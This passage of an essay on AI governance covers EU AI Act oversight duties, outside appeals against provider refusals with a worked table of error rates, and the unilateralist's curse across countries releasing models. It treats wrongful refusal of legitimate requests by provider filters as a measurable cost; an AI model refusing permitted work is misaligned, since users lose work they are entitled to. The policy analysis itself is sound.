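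### Oversight duties in European law

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The company that develops such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

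The Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. It therefore divides the decision between developer and user and lets neither waive it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, which is sensible because Anthropic's paid testers did badly at that task.

These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, most coding agents will fall outside the high-risk categories, just as they fall outside the human-review clauses in providers' usage policies.

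### Appeals for refused users

When a provider refuses a user, the user can do little except ask the same provider again. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the account bans that customers appealed in the first half of 2026, which suggests that appeals are worth having. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision.

Anthropic won in California partly because the government had penalised it without proper notice or a chance to respond, yet its own terms allow it to withdraw cybersecurity access at its sole discretion. The law treats the two cases differently because the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not companies. The practical effect can still be much the same for a security team that loses a tool during an emergency.

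An outside appeals body would review only the requests that a provider refuses. Suppose that good requests are worth +1 and harmful ones −1, that the provider wrongly refuses 16% of the good ones and wrongly allows 16% of the harmful ones, and that everyone it refuses appeals. The table shows the results if the appeals body's errors are independent of the provider's.

| | Good requests finally refused | Harmful requests finally allowed |
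|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 16% | 16% |
| Appeals body as accurate as the provider | 2.5% | 29% |
| Appeals body with errors half as large | 0.4% | 18% |

An appeals body that judges requests no better than the provider nearly doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, but one that judges well overturns almost all wrongful refusals with a small loss of safety. An appeals body could judge better if it had time to examine evidence that a filter never receives, such as a client's written permission for a security test. But careful review takes days, and Hugging Face needed an answer within hours. Appeals therefore suit lasting decisions, such as who may join a verified-access programme, better than single blocked requests.

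### The curse between nations

Governments and courts can correct a provider only within their jurisdiction. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when an act has international effects, deferring to national law only moves the unilateralist's curse from people to countries, because one country can still act for all. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature drops for everyone.

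The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that each country has five providers and a government that can veto them all, with errors of the usual size. For a harmful act worth −1, the chance that at least one provider goes ahead without being vetoed is 9% with one country, 18% with two, 38% with five and 85% with twenty. Few countries have leading AI companies today, so the chance is low for the most advanced hosted models. Many more countries have companies that could host an open-weight model.

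The June withdrawal showed the limits of one country's veto. The US government could make Fable unavailable to everyone, but it had no such power over Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Once a company has published a model's weights with its own government's permission, other governments can do little more than restrict the model's use in their own countries.

The letter also produced the curse in reverse, since users in Europe and Asia lost Fable because of a decision in which their governments had no part. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a wider shift that takes the question of who may use these models out of open politics. If every government with influence over a provider could stop a worldwide release, good models would often go unreleased. With five such governments, a release worth +1 would go ahead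 only 42% of the time.

A vote among countries would avoid both problems, as it does among individuals. But Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which four of five countries promise to respect the result, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead regardless. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth, since it would influence their choices without letting the vote limit its own. They also suggest that exclusion could encourage countries to accept majority decisions, but it wouldn't stop the fifth from acting.

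For now, countries are mostly building separate institutions. Germany is setting up an AI safety institute, and LawAI describes the scope of the institute's mandate as unsettled. The American review framework is secret, so other governments can't easily match its standards. These differences matter less for the everyday harm that careless agents do, because a permissive country adds only the damage done by agents that run there or through its providers. They matter more when a single act is enough to cause the harm, because a strict government then depends on every other government not to allow it.
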